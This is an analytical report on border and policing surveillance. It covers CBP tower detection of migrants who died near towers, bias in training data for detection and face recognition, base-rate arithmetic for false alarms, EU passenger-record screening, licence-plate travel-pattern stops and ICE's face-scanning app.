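Anduril argued that an incident near a tower does not prove a missed detection, and told the journalists that CBP operates the towers after delivery. CBP's Hilton Beckham said the agency judges the technology on detection, coordination of the response, agent safety and mission outcomes. General Dynamics referred the journalists to CBP, and Elbit did not reply.

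Anduril's point applies to every case in the count, not only to Morales Bernal's, since in any of them an agent may have dismissed a correct alert, or a patrol may have gone out and found nobody. People have drawn opposite conclusions from very similar evidence. In Tribuno del Pueblo, Meyer and Thomas describe a man named Mendoza who died of exposure on a ridge, and argue that Border Patrol "almost certainly monitored and recorded" his final steps. On their account, the cameras worked and the agency failed him. Someone who suspected the cameras could conclude from the same death that they had missed him.

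The total of 1,050 also leaves out everyone whom agents found alive because of a tower, so it can't yield a detection rate. Border Patrol has good reason to put towers where people cross, which is also where people die, so some deaths near towers would be expected even if every tower did some good. About three quarters of the remains in the study lay outside the range of any tower it analysed. Comparing suppliers by the number of deaths within range is risky too. A circle with a radius of 7.5 miles covers about 18 times as much ground as one with a radius of 2.8 kilometres, so a long-range tower will have more deaths within its advertised range even if it is just as good at finding people.

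The count still shows that being within a tower's advertised range is poor protection, and that the problem spans hundreds of towers. It also gives CBP more than a thousand cases to examine, but the agency doesn't formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected people who died. Beckham's reply is weakest here, because if CBP judges its towers on detection, deaths near them are some of the most useful evidence it could have.

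The tower's own data, together with the dispatch log, would usually be enough to separate the causes:

| Cause | What the data would show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broken equipment | No signal from the radar or camera that day | Repairs and spare parts |
| Terrain | A working tower, and a track that stops at a ridge or never starts | Another tower or a drone |
| Misclassification | A track with the wrong label, such as "animal" | Better training data, or alerts for doubtful cases |
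| Unanswered alert | A correct alert and no patrol | More agents nearby, or stricter rules on dismissing alerts |

Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death, and it usually deletes footage after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review. After Gómez Hernández's remains were recovered, there should have been about two weeks left to save any footage.

CBP could also measure the detection rate directly, without waiting for a death. It could send agents across a valley at known times and count how many of them the tower reports. A cheaper method is to check the tower against a second system. Suppose buried sensors record 200 groups in a month, and the tower reports 150 of them. The tower's detection rate is then about 75 percent. If it reported 240 groups in all, about 320 probably crossed (240 divided by 0.75). The estimated detection rate will be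 too high if both systems tend to miss the same people, such as those who keep to rocky ground, so the agency would still need some test walks.

The journalists' investigation includes similar proposals. According to *Media Monitor*, they want CBP to audit all deaths near towers, check each new death against its internal tower database, and keep better records of deaths and of arrests that began with a tower. GAO had found that many deaths never reached CBP's tracking system, and in 2017 it found the data on technology and arrests unreliable. Sources told the journalists that nobody has ever done such an audit, although CBP has been able to since at least 2015.

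A more basic problem is that CBP has never settled how to judge whether the towers succeed. *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) made this complaint after 15 years of "smart wall" projects. RAND, a research organisation, concluded in a 2020 report that the outcomes that would show the towers' success "are not directly observable". It also judged that their likely effect in deterring crossings outweighs any gain in knowing what is happening on the ground. If deterrence is the main benefit, a tower could succeed while missing many of the people who come anyway. That is a reasonable defence of a tower as a border barrier, but a bad one of a tower as a way of saving lives.

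### The duty to rescue

Most people accept that someone who can easily save a life ought to do so. An agent who sees on a screen that a man has stopped walking at midday in July, and who has a patrol free, clearly has this duty. If the software has labelled the man a cow, the agent doesn't know he is in danger and has done nothing wrong. But the agency chose the software, the repair budget and the rule for when to send an alert, and it decided not to look into deaths near its towers. Not knowing about a danger doesn't excuse an organisation that could easily have found out about it.

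CBP has a duty to help people in danger even if, as its defenders could argue, the towers exist to catch people and those who cross a desert have chosen the risk. A fishing boat that picks up a distress call has to respond even though its business is fish, and coastguards rescue reckless sailors. The defenders' points do reasonably limit the duty. CBP has no obligation to build a tower wherever someone might get lost, and an agent can't be blamed for failing to reach everybody. The duty is strongest where the agency already has a working camera pointed at the person and an agent only has to drive there to help.

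An agency owes migrants more than a bystander does if its towers push them towards danger. Coda Story describes a 2019 study by researchers from the University of Arizona and Earlham College, which found that towers and ground sensors in southern Arizona forced migrants onto more dangerous desert routes, with a greater risk of dehydration and heat exposure. If that is right, the towers are partly responsible for some deaths far from any tower, and a count of deaths within range leaves these out. Coda Story also notes that there is little research on the subject, so the evidence is weaker than some critics' confidence suggests. Smugglers' choices, border walls and the weather also affect where people walk. But an agency that counts on its towers to deter migrants can hardly deny that they change people's routes.

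Type Investigations' *911 on the border* (2024) found that Border Patrol appears to pick up thousands of migrant callers alive. The same agents also pursue migrants, and the investigation's records showed that pursuit can put people in danger, with some drowning or falling off cliffs. Agents and critics both told the reporters that rescue and enforcement are intertwined, but only the critics saw this as a problem. A lost migrant who expects to be arrested therefore has a reason to stay out of a tower's sight until it is too late to be rescued.

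Enforcement and rescue also call for different settings, because missing a few crossers in exchange for fewer false alarms may be acceptable in enforcement but usually isn't in rescue. If missing a person in danger is 100 times as bad as a wasted check, an agent should look at any track with more than about a 1 percent chance of being such a person, including some that the software labels as cattle. Doing this every day would be impractical because agents would spend their shifts checking cattle. It would be much easier to justify on the hottest afternoons, or after a family has reported someone missing, when the same doubtful track is far more likely to be a person who will die without help.

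## How gaps and bias in training data become errors in the field

A border agent can check a doubtful track only if the software has produced the track and marked it as doubtful. Whether it does depends largely on its training data, which can leave out some people and conditions, carry labels that are little more than guesses, or come from a place unlike the one where the system now works. Retraining the system on its own output also brings back old errors.

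*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses "bias" only for an unintended tilt towards or against certain groups that is systemic and unfair. By this definition, software that misses people in wheelchairs because its training data included none is biased, while software that misses everyone in fog is inaccurate but not biased, because it fails for all groups equally.

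### Who and what the cameras filmed

GDIT's border towers run software from PureTech Systems that was trained on years of footage from earlier systems, according to GovTech's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego*. This is a sensible choice because old border footage shows real deserts, cattle and people trying not to be seen. SIPRI recommends data from the intended place of use for much the same reason.

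An archive holds only what someone filmed and kept, and Border Patrol usually deletes footage after 30 days. If the surviving clips come mostly from cases in which an agent noticed someone, they will show many people walking over open ground and very few who crawled, hid or collapsed under a bush. They will show nobody the earlier system missed completely, unless someone searched hours of apparently empty footage. New software trained on these clips would mostly learn to find the people the old system already found.

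An overall detection rate can hide this. Here is a hypothetical test with 1,000 clips:

| What the clip shows | Clips | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person walking | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| A group, or someone lying down | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All clips | 1,000 | 932 | 93.2% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 93.2 percent even though 30 of the software's 68 misses came from the 50 harder clips, which include the people most likely to need rescue. If the software missed all 50, the overall rate would still be 91.2 percent, so a buyer who sees only the total would hardly notice the difference.

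Testers should report results for each category separately, which requires enough clips of the rare ones. With only 50 clips, a measured rate of 40 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 54 percent. To get within five percentage points, the tester would need around 370 clips of groups and people lying down. A test set with the same mix as the archive would need more than 7,000 clips to include that many, so it makes more sense to collect the rare cases deliberately.

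### What the labels assume

If an annotator labels a distant child as a dog, a second annotator can check the clip and correct the error. Checking the clip doesn't help when the label describes something the camera can't capture.

Mike Wagner, a GDIT vice president, told reporters that the software had learned to flag when "that person has a large backpack that might be carrying narcotics". The camera can't see narcotics, so the software uses the backpack as a proxy, or indirect sign, for them. But hikers and anyone else crossing a desert on foot need to carry water, which could also explain a large backpack.

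Border Patrol would need to know what was in everyone's bags to measure how well a large backpack predicts drug smuggling, but it only learns what was in the bags of people it stopped. If agents mostly stop people with large backpacks, their records will show that most of the drugs they seized were in large backpacks, regardless of what other smugglers were carrying. Software trained on those records will reproduce the agents' suspicion and present it as a finding.

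Wagner's other example was a person with a long rifle. That is a better label because a rifle is visible on camera, but carrying one doesn't prove that someone is a threat on land where people hunt. SIPRI describes the same problem in war. Software whose training data showed enemies as groups of young men with guns might classify men who are hunting, or celebrating with gunfire, as fighters.

Software can also pick up a proxy that nobody chose. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a submarine's surveillance software can't classify a fishing boat as civilian or military. A heat map of the parts of the image that influenced each score shows that the boat's harpoon wrongly raised the military score. The scenario comes from people at HENSOLDT, a German sensor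 manufacturer, and the Fraunhofer research organisation, and it illustrates a design, not a field trial. Still, a heat map like this would give a reviewer a specific reason to distrust the score, which the score alone can't provide.

### When the site is not the one in the footage

Software can become less accurate without anyone changing it. If the hypothetical software from the table were used on a trail where 40 percent of the clips showed groups or people lying down, its overall detection rate would fall from 93.2 to 73.6 percent, even though its rate for each kind of clip stayed the same.

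GDIT has put up 203 towers along the northern and southern borders, and most of the towers CBP plans to add will cover coasts and waters. Footage from Arizona contains little snow and few boats. GDIT's towers can also monitor six to ten miles of terrain, and a person appears a quarter as tall in the picture at eight miles as at two. If the older cameras mostly recorded people at shorter range, the software was trained on few figures that small.

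Face recognition can fail outside familiar conditions. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a "capture envelope" in a talk titled *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). This is the range of pose, light, sharpness and resolution within which an algorithm works properly. Within it, the technology is now extremely good. The newest algorithms picked Grother's 2004 portrait out of a database of 12 million people, even from a photo in full profile.

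Face recognition software can return a wrong answer with high confidence, when returning no result would be safer, if an image falls outside the conditions in which the software performs best. Grother shows that a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels can score as a strong match with a different person. False matches also increase as the head turns away from the camera. These errors are a reason for caution about ICE's Mobile Fortify app, because a hurried photo taken in the street may fall well outside those conditions.

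### When alerts become the next training data

Suppose 100 groups cross each of two valleys every month. Border Patrol has ten patrols, and each finds five groups a month. Out of habit, the agency starts with six patrols in the east valley and four in the west, so agents find 30 groups in the east and 20 in the west. If it then assigns patrols in proportion to past detections, it will repeat the same 60/40 split every month, and the east will keep appearing 50 percent busier in the data.

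A small real difference in traffic makes this worse. If the east valley had 10 percent more traffic, and the agency reassigned patrols each month according to the previous month's detections, about 82 percent of the patrols would be there after a year.

One example comes from predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that an algorithm trained on police records of drug crime in Oakland would send officers back to neighbourhoods they already policed heavily. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this problem mathematically and proposed ways to correct it.

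The agency can correct the counts for the two valleys by dividing the number of groups found by the number of patrols. Thirty groups over six patrols and 20 groups over four both come to five per patrol, so the valleys are equally busy. But the agency can do this only if it records where it looked as well as what it found. Sending one or two patrols to places chosen at random would also help.

Towers can help break the loop, since a tower in each valley keeps counting wherever the patrols go. This works only if the agency doesn't limit towers to places where it has already found people. But GovTech cites a DHS-funded study that found "strong evidence" that an earlier programme, the Integrated Fixed Towers, reduced apprehensions, and an official who explained that people often walked around the towers. A falling count at a tower may therefore mean that people have moved out of its view.

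Retraining can create a second loop inside the software. In the hypothetical test, groups and people lying down made up 5 percent of the clips but only 20 of the 932 detections. If the supplier retrains the software on the people it detected, groups and people lying down fall to about 2 percent of the training data, and the software has even fewer examples of the cases it handles worst. The outcome is worse still if people the software misclassified as cattle go back into the archive as examples of cattle.

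SIPRI warns that a system that keeps learning from its users may also adopt an individual user's preferences. A border agent who always dismisses alerts about small, slow figures, perhaps because most turn out to be deer, could teach the software not to report children.

### What the face recognition tests measured

The best numbers on how errors differ between groups come from face recognition. In 2019 NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently depending on a person's sex, age or racial background. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes its current test of database searches, which compared photos of 654,431 adults from application offices with a database of 349,746 people photographed at border crossings. NIST divided them into eight groups by sex and region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe).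 It used birthplace because it had records of country of birth but not of ethnicity.

A false match occurs when the software links someone who isn't in the database to someone who is. NIST set a single threshold for each algorithm so that about 2 in every 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who weren't in the database produced a false match. It then counted false matches for other groups at the same threshold. In one of its examples, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, which would mean roughly 400 false matches per 1,000 searches. In another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

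Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the make-up of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. Having more people in a group creates more chances of a false match within that group. This difference in size accounts for a factor of about three, and the remaining factor of roughly 60 has to come from the algorithm.

False match rates also vary with age. Grother's talk includes results for one 2023 algorithm, which wrongly matched photos of two different people in about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but in about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. According to NIST, false matches are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions.

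NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes most false matches to anatomical similarity between faces, but the agency also blames training data that includes too few people from some groups. The evidence suggests that training plays a large role in the gaps between groups. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, so an algorithm trained on enough of these faces can evidently distinguish ones that another algorithm confuses.

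Misses, in which the software fails to link two photos of the same person, vary much less between groups than false matches do. They often result from poor photographs, such as when a camera underexposes dark skin or isn't tilted to fit a very tall person in the frame. Better lighting and a movable camera can prevent many of these misses without new training data.

False face recognition matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and federal regulators found that false matches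 were more common in its shops in mainly Black and Asian communities.

None of these figures measures how often a border tower misses a Black migrant or a child. NIST complains that people confuse detection with recognition. A tower has to detect whether a distant shape is a person, usually without a useful view of the face. Height, posture, movement and contrast with the ground probably matter more for this than facial features. Skin tone could affect a daylight camera through exposure, but it should make little difference to radar.

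Face recognition results show that a system can be excellent on average and much worse for some groups. Test walks in front of a surveillance tower should therefore include volunteers of different heights, ages and skin tones, who walk, crawl and lie down, by day and night, alone and in groups. The tester would then publish the detection rate and the number of trials for each combination that matters.

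### Labels in a war zone

Engineers need ground truth, the correct answers to check labels against. At the border, an agent can often drive out and see whether the system labeled a cow as a person. In a war, nobody may be able to check safely, and after an air strike it may be impossible to establish who the dead were. If analysts then record them as fighters because they were men of a certain age in a certain place, the record will support the same assumption next time. A background paper by SIPRI (2024) gives this assumption as an example of bias.

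Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, observe that policy debates often mention bias but rarely discuss in depth how it leads to harm. A longer report from their institute, SIPRI, tries to fill that gap. It draws on a literature review, interviews with five experts and a meeting in Stockholm where 15 experts worked through hypothetical cases, so it can explain how errors might arise but not how often they do.

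Gaps and bias in training data can lead to civilian harm in two ways. In the first, the software mistakes a protected person for a target. A man who doesn't respond to a shouted order may be deaf, but software trained on little data about people with disabilities could classify his silence as hostile. Prepaid phones may suggest membership of an armed group in one place but be what everyone uses in another. In the second, the software fails to detect civilians. If a system estimates the number of civilians from phone activity, it will undercount people who can't afford phones, and a commander may approve an attack believing that few people are nearby.

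Training a system to recognize surrender is especially hard. The experts considered a weapon that would hold its fire when it detected arms raised above the head. But the way people surrender varies from place to place, and surrender is rare enough that datasets contain few examples. As in the hypothetical tower test, a system could have an excellent overall score and still fail to recognize any surrenders, which are the cases that matter most.

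War also makes training data outdated. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 percent of a population in peacetime to as much as 30 percent in a conflict. Civilians also flee, and change when and where they travel. A dataset that described the population accurately before the war may be badly wrong a year later.

Defenders of military AI can point out that soldiers relied on crude proxies long before they had software, which SIPRI accepts. Software's mistakes are much easier to measure than a sentry's, because an army can run the software on the same thousand clips under controlled conditions. But this requires reliable labels for the clips. Without them, it is safer to limit the software to identifying what a sensor can detect. Another analyst can check "person carrying a rifle" against the image, whereas "fighter" includes a judgement about the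 person's role in the war.

Most of the experts whom SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons storage facilities, because identifying these depends less on interpreting human behaviour.

### Which remedies work

Documentation is the cheapest remedy. SIPRI's experts thought that operators should know what the training data included, how people labelled it, how the developer trained the system and how it performed in tests. The documentation for a border tower could be a few pages listing the locations and seasons in the footage, the share filmed at night, and the number of clips with children, groups and people lying down. It doesn't correct errors, but it shows a buyer where to expect them. The main obstacle is commercial secrecy. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they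 would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many other states would insist on it.

Local testing is more valuable, because it can expose a weakness even if the supplier reveals nothing about the training data. NIST recommends tests before deployment and further tests on the working system, including large batches of searches run offline. The test clips must not come from the same archive as the training data, or they will probably have the same gaps. Testing also depends on the agency wanting to find weaknesses, and GAO's *DHS Could Better Address Bias Risk and Enhance Privacy Protections* (2024) found that DHS had no procedure for assessing the risk of bias across all its monitoring technologies.

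Making the match threshold stricter is a quick way to reduce false matches, but it also makes the software miss more people who are in the database. NIST gives a toy example with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the software is 100 times as likely to confuse two women as two men. A thousand searches for women and a thousand for men who aren't in the database produce about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men. Women make up a fifth of the database but account for 96 percent of the false matches. NIST advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches. In this example, that protects women but increases missed matches for both women and men.

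Separate thresholds for each group would avoid some of that loss. However, a face recognition system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photo, and if it could, the agency would have to sort people by sex or ethnicity before searching for them. Adjustment is easier for surveillance towers, which can use different thresholds for night, long range or extreme heat without classifying people by identity.

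Retraining is the only one of these remedies that addresses the cause. NIST reports that some developers have reduced the differences between groups since 2019, and the algorithm that stayed within a factor of three shows that large gaps are avoidable. Agencies that buy their software may find it more practical to choose a better algorithm than to repair a bad one. If they do retrain, the new examples should come from the system's misses, which they can find through other sensors, test walks and searches of footage the system marked as empty. They should then repeat the whole test, because a system that gets better at detecting people lying down may also raise more false alarms about rocks.

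The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 that, as Anneken and colleagues summarise them, call for diverse training data and continued monitoring for harm. That is the right approach, but principles of this kind don't specify how many clips of children are enough or who has to stop using the system if the results are poor. A purchase contract could specify both.

### Does better data mean more surveillance?

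Making a dataset more representative of a particular place requires recording more about the people who live there, and some of the experts whom SIPRI consulted called surveillance the flipside of such data. For example, NIST could measure disparities in face recognition errors only because it had photos of hundreds of thousands of people who had gone to an application office or crossed a border.

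The objection is much weaker for the basic task of finding people in a landscape. Paid volunteers can lie under bushes, carry backpacks and walk in groups, and they can agree beforehand to be recorded. An agency can also label its existing footage better before it collects more. Neither step requires it to keep images of residents for training, which would be a separate intrusion.

The objection that filling data gaps requires more surveillance is strongest when the software has to interpret how people behave. It would need recordings of many funerals, market days and religious festivals in a particular valley to learn what is normal there, and volunteers can't convincingly stage a community's whole way of life. SIPRI suggests involving cultural advisers when developers choose data and proxies. Advisers could warn that men in a certain district carry rifles at weddings, which might prevent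 a terrible mistake without more footage. But if the software still needed years of intimate recordings to tell a wedding from a militia, that would be a good argument against giving it the task.

Greater accuracy does not always benefit the people under surveillance. A lost migrant benefits if a surveillance tower gets better at detecting people who have collapsed. But a community that police already watch more closely than its neighbours may gain little from software that recognises its members more reliably. Fewer false matches would spare some of them a wrongful arrest, but would not justify the extra surveillance. An agency that asks for more data should therefore name the error it wants to reduce, show that staged or existing footage can't reduce it, and stop collecting once tests show that the error has fallen far enough.

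## How rare targets produce many false alarms

Better training data can reduce a surveillance system's error rate, but it doesn't make the targets less rare. If almost nobody in a crowd is a smuggler or a terrorist, even a system that rarely makes a mistake about any one person will be wrong about most of the people it flags. A surveillance tower in an empty valley has less of this problem because a fair share of the large moving shapes in its view are people. The problem is worst for systems that screen millions of airline passengers, drivers or faces.

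### Why a 99.5 percent accurate system is usually wrong

The base rate is how common real targets are among everyone watched. The false-alarm rate is the share of people who are not targets but whom the system flags anyway. Together with the detection rate, they determine precision:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a million travellers pass through an airport and 100 of them are real targets, a base rate of 0.01 percent. A system with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent correctly flags 90 of the targets, but it also flags about 5,000 of the other 999,900 travellers. Only 90 of roughly 5,090 alerts are correct, a precision of 1.8 percent.

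This system classifies 99.5 percent of all travellers correctly, and its supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99.99 percent correctly.

A flagged traveller has about a 1 in 57 chance of being a target, compared with 1 in 10,000 for travellers in general. An alert is therefore a good guide to where to look next, but very poor evidence against any one person. Concluding from a 90 percent detection rate that a flagged traveller is probably guilty is the base-rate fallacy.

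Detecting more targets would barely improve precision, which would rise only to 2 percent even if the system caught all 100. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

Screening fewer people helps much more. If good intelligence narrowed the million travellers to 10,000 who included 80 of the targets, the same software would produce 72 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, a precision of 59 percent. But 28 targets would get through instead of 10.

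### Choosing the threshold

The agency can also change how suspicious a traveller must look before the system sends an alert. These hypothetical figures are for the same million travellers:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Low | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
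| High | 60% | 0.05% | 60 | 40 | 500 | 11% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.005% | 30 | 70 | 50 | 38% |

Even the very high threshold produces more false alarms than correct alerts, and it misses most of the targets.

Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 4,500 innocent travellers and lets 30 more targets through, which is 150 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. An agency that keeps the low threshold is in effect treating one missed target as at least as bad as 150 false alarms. That is easy to defend when the agency is looking for bombs, but absurd when it is looking for people carrying too many cigarettes. Engineers can measure how many false alarms come with each extra detection, but how many to accept is a moral and political decision. Officials also have a reason to set the threshold too low, because missing an attacker may end their careers, while wrongly flagging a traveller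 usually causes only annoyance.

### Screening passenger records in Europe

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to give national authorities their booking records for flights into and out of the EU. The records cover 19 categories of data, including names, payment details and nationality. Software compares them with police databases or with preset criteria for suspicious travel, and a person must check every match before the police or border guards receive it.

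Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU, based on a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent among 500 million passengers. Nobody outside the authorities knows the real figure, because the directive doesn't require member states to report their false-alarm rates. Even unbiased software would flag far more innocent people than criminals.

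The EU's Court of Justice upheld the system in 2022 but limited its use. On flights within the EU, authorities may screen only selected routes or travel patterns unless there is a genuine terrorist threat. Wernick and colleagues criticize the court for relying on human checks and not addressing the base rate. The criticism is fair, but the limit on flights within the EU should help in practice, because well-chosen routes have a higher base rate. The limit doesn't apply to flights into and out of the EU, where the authorities screen everyone.

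The paper's main contribution is an attempt to measure how many false alarms the public will accept. It uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which whether a flow of information fits the norms of its original setting depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. When a passenger gives an airline a card number to pay for a seat, the airline can send it to the bank without breaking those norms. Whether the state's use of the payment to look for criminals also fits them depends on what passengers can reasonably expect of air travel.

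The survey took place in Finland in April 2023 and included 1,550 adults chosen to represent the population. About half answered questions about air travel and the rest about ferries. Each respondent read that software had flagged some of a group of 200 passengers, and that police then found that between zero and four of those flagged were criminals and between one and 30 were innocent. Respondents chose whether to prioritize catching criminals, even with more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even with fewer alerts about criminals.

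Each answer gave only a range for the acceptable number of false alarms. Someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security presumably accepted more than ten, while someone who chose privacy wanted fewer. From these ranges, a statistical model estimated an acceptable level of about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers, or 12.9 percent, and 22 per 200 ferry passengers, or 11.1 percent. Estimates by group ranged from 9.7 percent for men asked about ferries to 14.7 percent for women asked about flights.

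At a false alarm rate of 12.9 percent, the airport in the first example would flag 129,000 innocent travellers to find 90 targets. Wernick and colleagues calculate that the EU would need capacity for about 140,000 manual checks a day.

There are good reasons not to treat the figures as permission. Respondents chose between two general statements about security and privacy, and many may have barely considered the number they were shown. The number of criminals caught had no detectable effect on their answers, although it ought to matter a great deal whether the system caught four people or nobody. The scenario also made criminals look common. Two in 200 passengers is a base rate of 1 percent, 100 times the rate in the airport example. Several estimates are also close to 30, the largest number of false alarms shown to any respondent, so they depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

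The paper points out that Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and that people may think false alarms happen to other people. Only 2.1 percent of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. The survey also described to respondents the best possible case, in which police correctly sorted the innocent passengers from the criminals.

The gap between planes and ferries is more reliable, because respondents were randomly assigned to one of them. People accepted more screening in the air, as contextual integrity would predict, since they are used to airport security. But this shows a weakness in using the theory to guide policy, because if habit makes surveillance acceptable, a government can change the norm by introducing surveillance slowly. The survey measured acceptance, which is different from legitimacy, as with Tyler's interviews in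 Chicago.

### Suspicious journeys by car

US Border Patrol similarly flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. It uses an algorithm and a network of cameras that read licence plates, as Tau and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The police find a reason, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, and question the driver, who does not know that the journey prompted the stop.

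Agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Smugglers do make short trips to the border, but so do many more people who have relatives, customers or meetings there.

In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, and went to a business meeting with a colleague. At Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies in Bexar County stopped him on the way home. They held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One of the deputies remarked, "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens."

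By contrast, a former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that the programme in California found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official, from a different sector, knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone.

The formula helps to judge these claims. Suppose one car in 1,000 carries contraband and the system flags half of those cars. For 85 percent of its alerts to be correct, it could flag only about 1 in 11,000 innocent cars. Software that looks for quick trips and odd routes is unlikely to be that accurate. It is more plausible that an experienced agent picked a few cars from a long list, in which case the 85 percent measures the agent's choices more than the algorithm's. For one search in ten to succeed, the system could flag up to 0.45 percent of innocent cars, or about 1 in 220, which is much more plausible.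 But the deputy was making a remark at the roadside, not reporting a statistic, and nobody has published the number of stops.

CBP says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework". It declined to give operational details, citing national security. Such a framework can restrict who uses the data and for what purpose, but the agency can't know whether a travel pattern is worth acting on unless it counts the stops that found nothing.

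Schott sued, and in September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for unconstitutional traffic stops, according to *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represented him. Fox (2026) called the verdict "an indictment of the modern mass surveillance dragnet" in *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. But the jury found against the county, which made the stops, and not against Border Patrol, which had asked for Schott's.

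### Wrong names and missing matches

Mobile Fortify, the immigration agents' face-scanning app, can fail in two ways. It can give the wrong name, or it can find no match.

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, agents scanned a detained woman's face, and ICE's facial recognition app returned two different names, neither of them hers, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. In NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026), the lawyer Stephen Manning gave a matching account of a client, a farmworker whom ICE detained after stopping the van she was riding in.

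In January 2026, agents near Minneapolis boxed in the car of Luis Martinez, a US citizen, and scanned his face from inches away. The scan found no match, and they released him only when he produced his passport, Burke and Tau (2026) reported in *Department of Homeland Security intensifies surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens*. Lawyers told NPR about other clients whom agents took into custody even though the app had failed to identify them.

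DHS defends the app by saying it uses a "deliberately high matching threshold", which should mean fewer wrong names but more missed matches. A missed match at an airport lets a passenger walk through, but on a street in Minneapolis it can prolong a detention, because agents there may treat an unidentified person as a suspect. A higher threshold therefore protects people only if agents do not treat "no match" as evidence.

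The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the database. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives the total for the government databases behind the app, while IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* cites ICE documents that put the number of images at 200 million. Suppose very accurate software wrongly matches only one pair of photos in 10 billion, and its errors are independent. Someone who isn't in the database would have a 2 percent chance of at least one false match with 200 million images and an 11 percent chance with 1.2 billion. Real systems may search only part of the collection, so these figures illustrate the effect of scale and don't estimate the app's error rate.

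That rate is unknown. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that DHS had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026. A handful of documented errors among that many scans could mean that mistakes are rare, or that most people who suffer one never reach a lawyer or a reporter. (Group differences in error rates, which are large for some algorithms, add to the uncertainty.)

How far agents can trust a match also depends on whom they scan. Suppose an app has the detection and false-alarm rates from the airport example. If half the people agents scan have deportation orders, more than 99 percent of the app's matches to such orders will be correct. If 1 in 100 has one, the figure is 65 percent, and if 1 in 1,000 does, it is 15 percent. An app that works well on people whom agents already have good reason to suspect could therefore do badly in general use. This is a serious concern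 about the plan, reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026), to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app for checking immigration status.

### Is a false alarm only a second look?

Defenders can accept this arithmetic and still argue that it matters little, because an alert only prompts someone to take a second look. If each look took ten minutes, checking all 5,090 alerts from the airport would take about 850 hours. That is less than ten hours per target found, which would be well worth the time for serious crimes.

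A second check can also make the result far more accurate. Suppose an officer checks each flagged traveller against separate evidence, and this check picks out 90 percent of the targets and 5 percent of the innocent people. That leaves 81 targets and 250 innocent people, so precision rises from under 2 percent to about 24 percent. A third, equally accurate check using different evidence from the first two would raise it to 85 percent.

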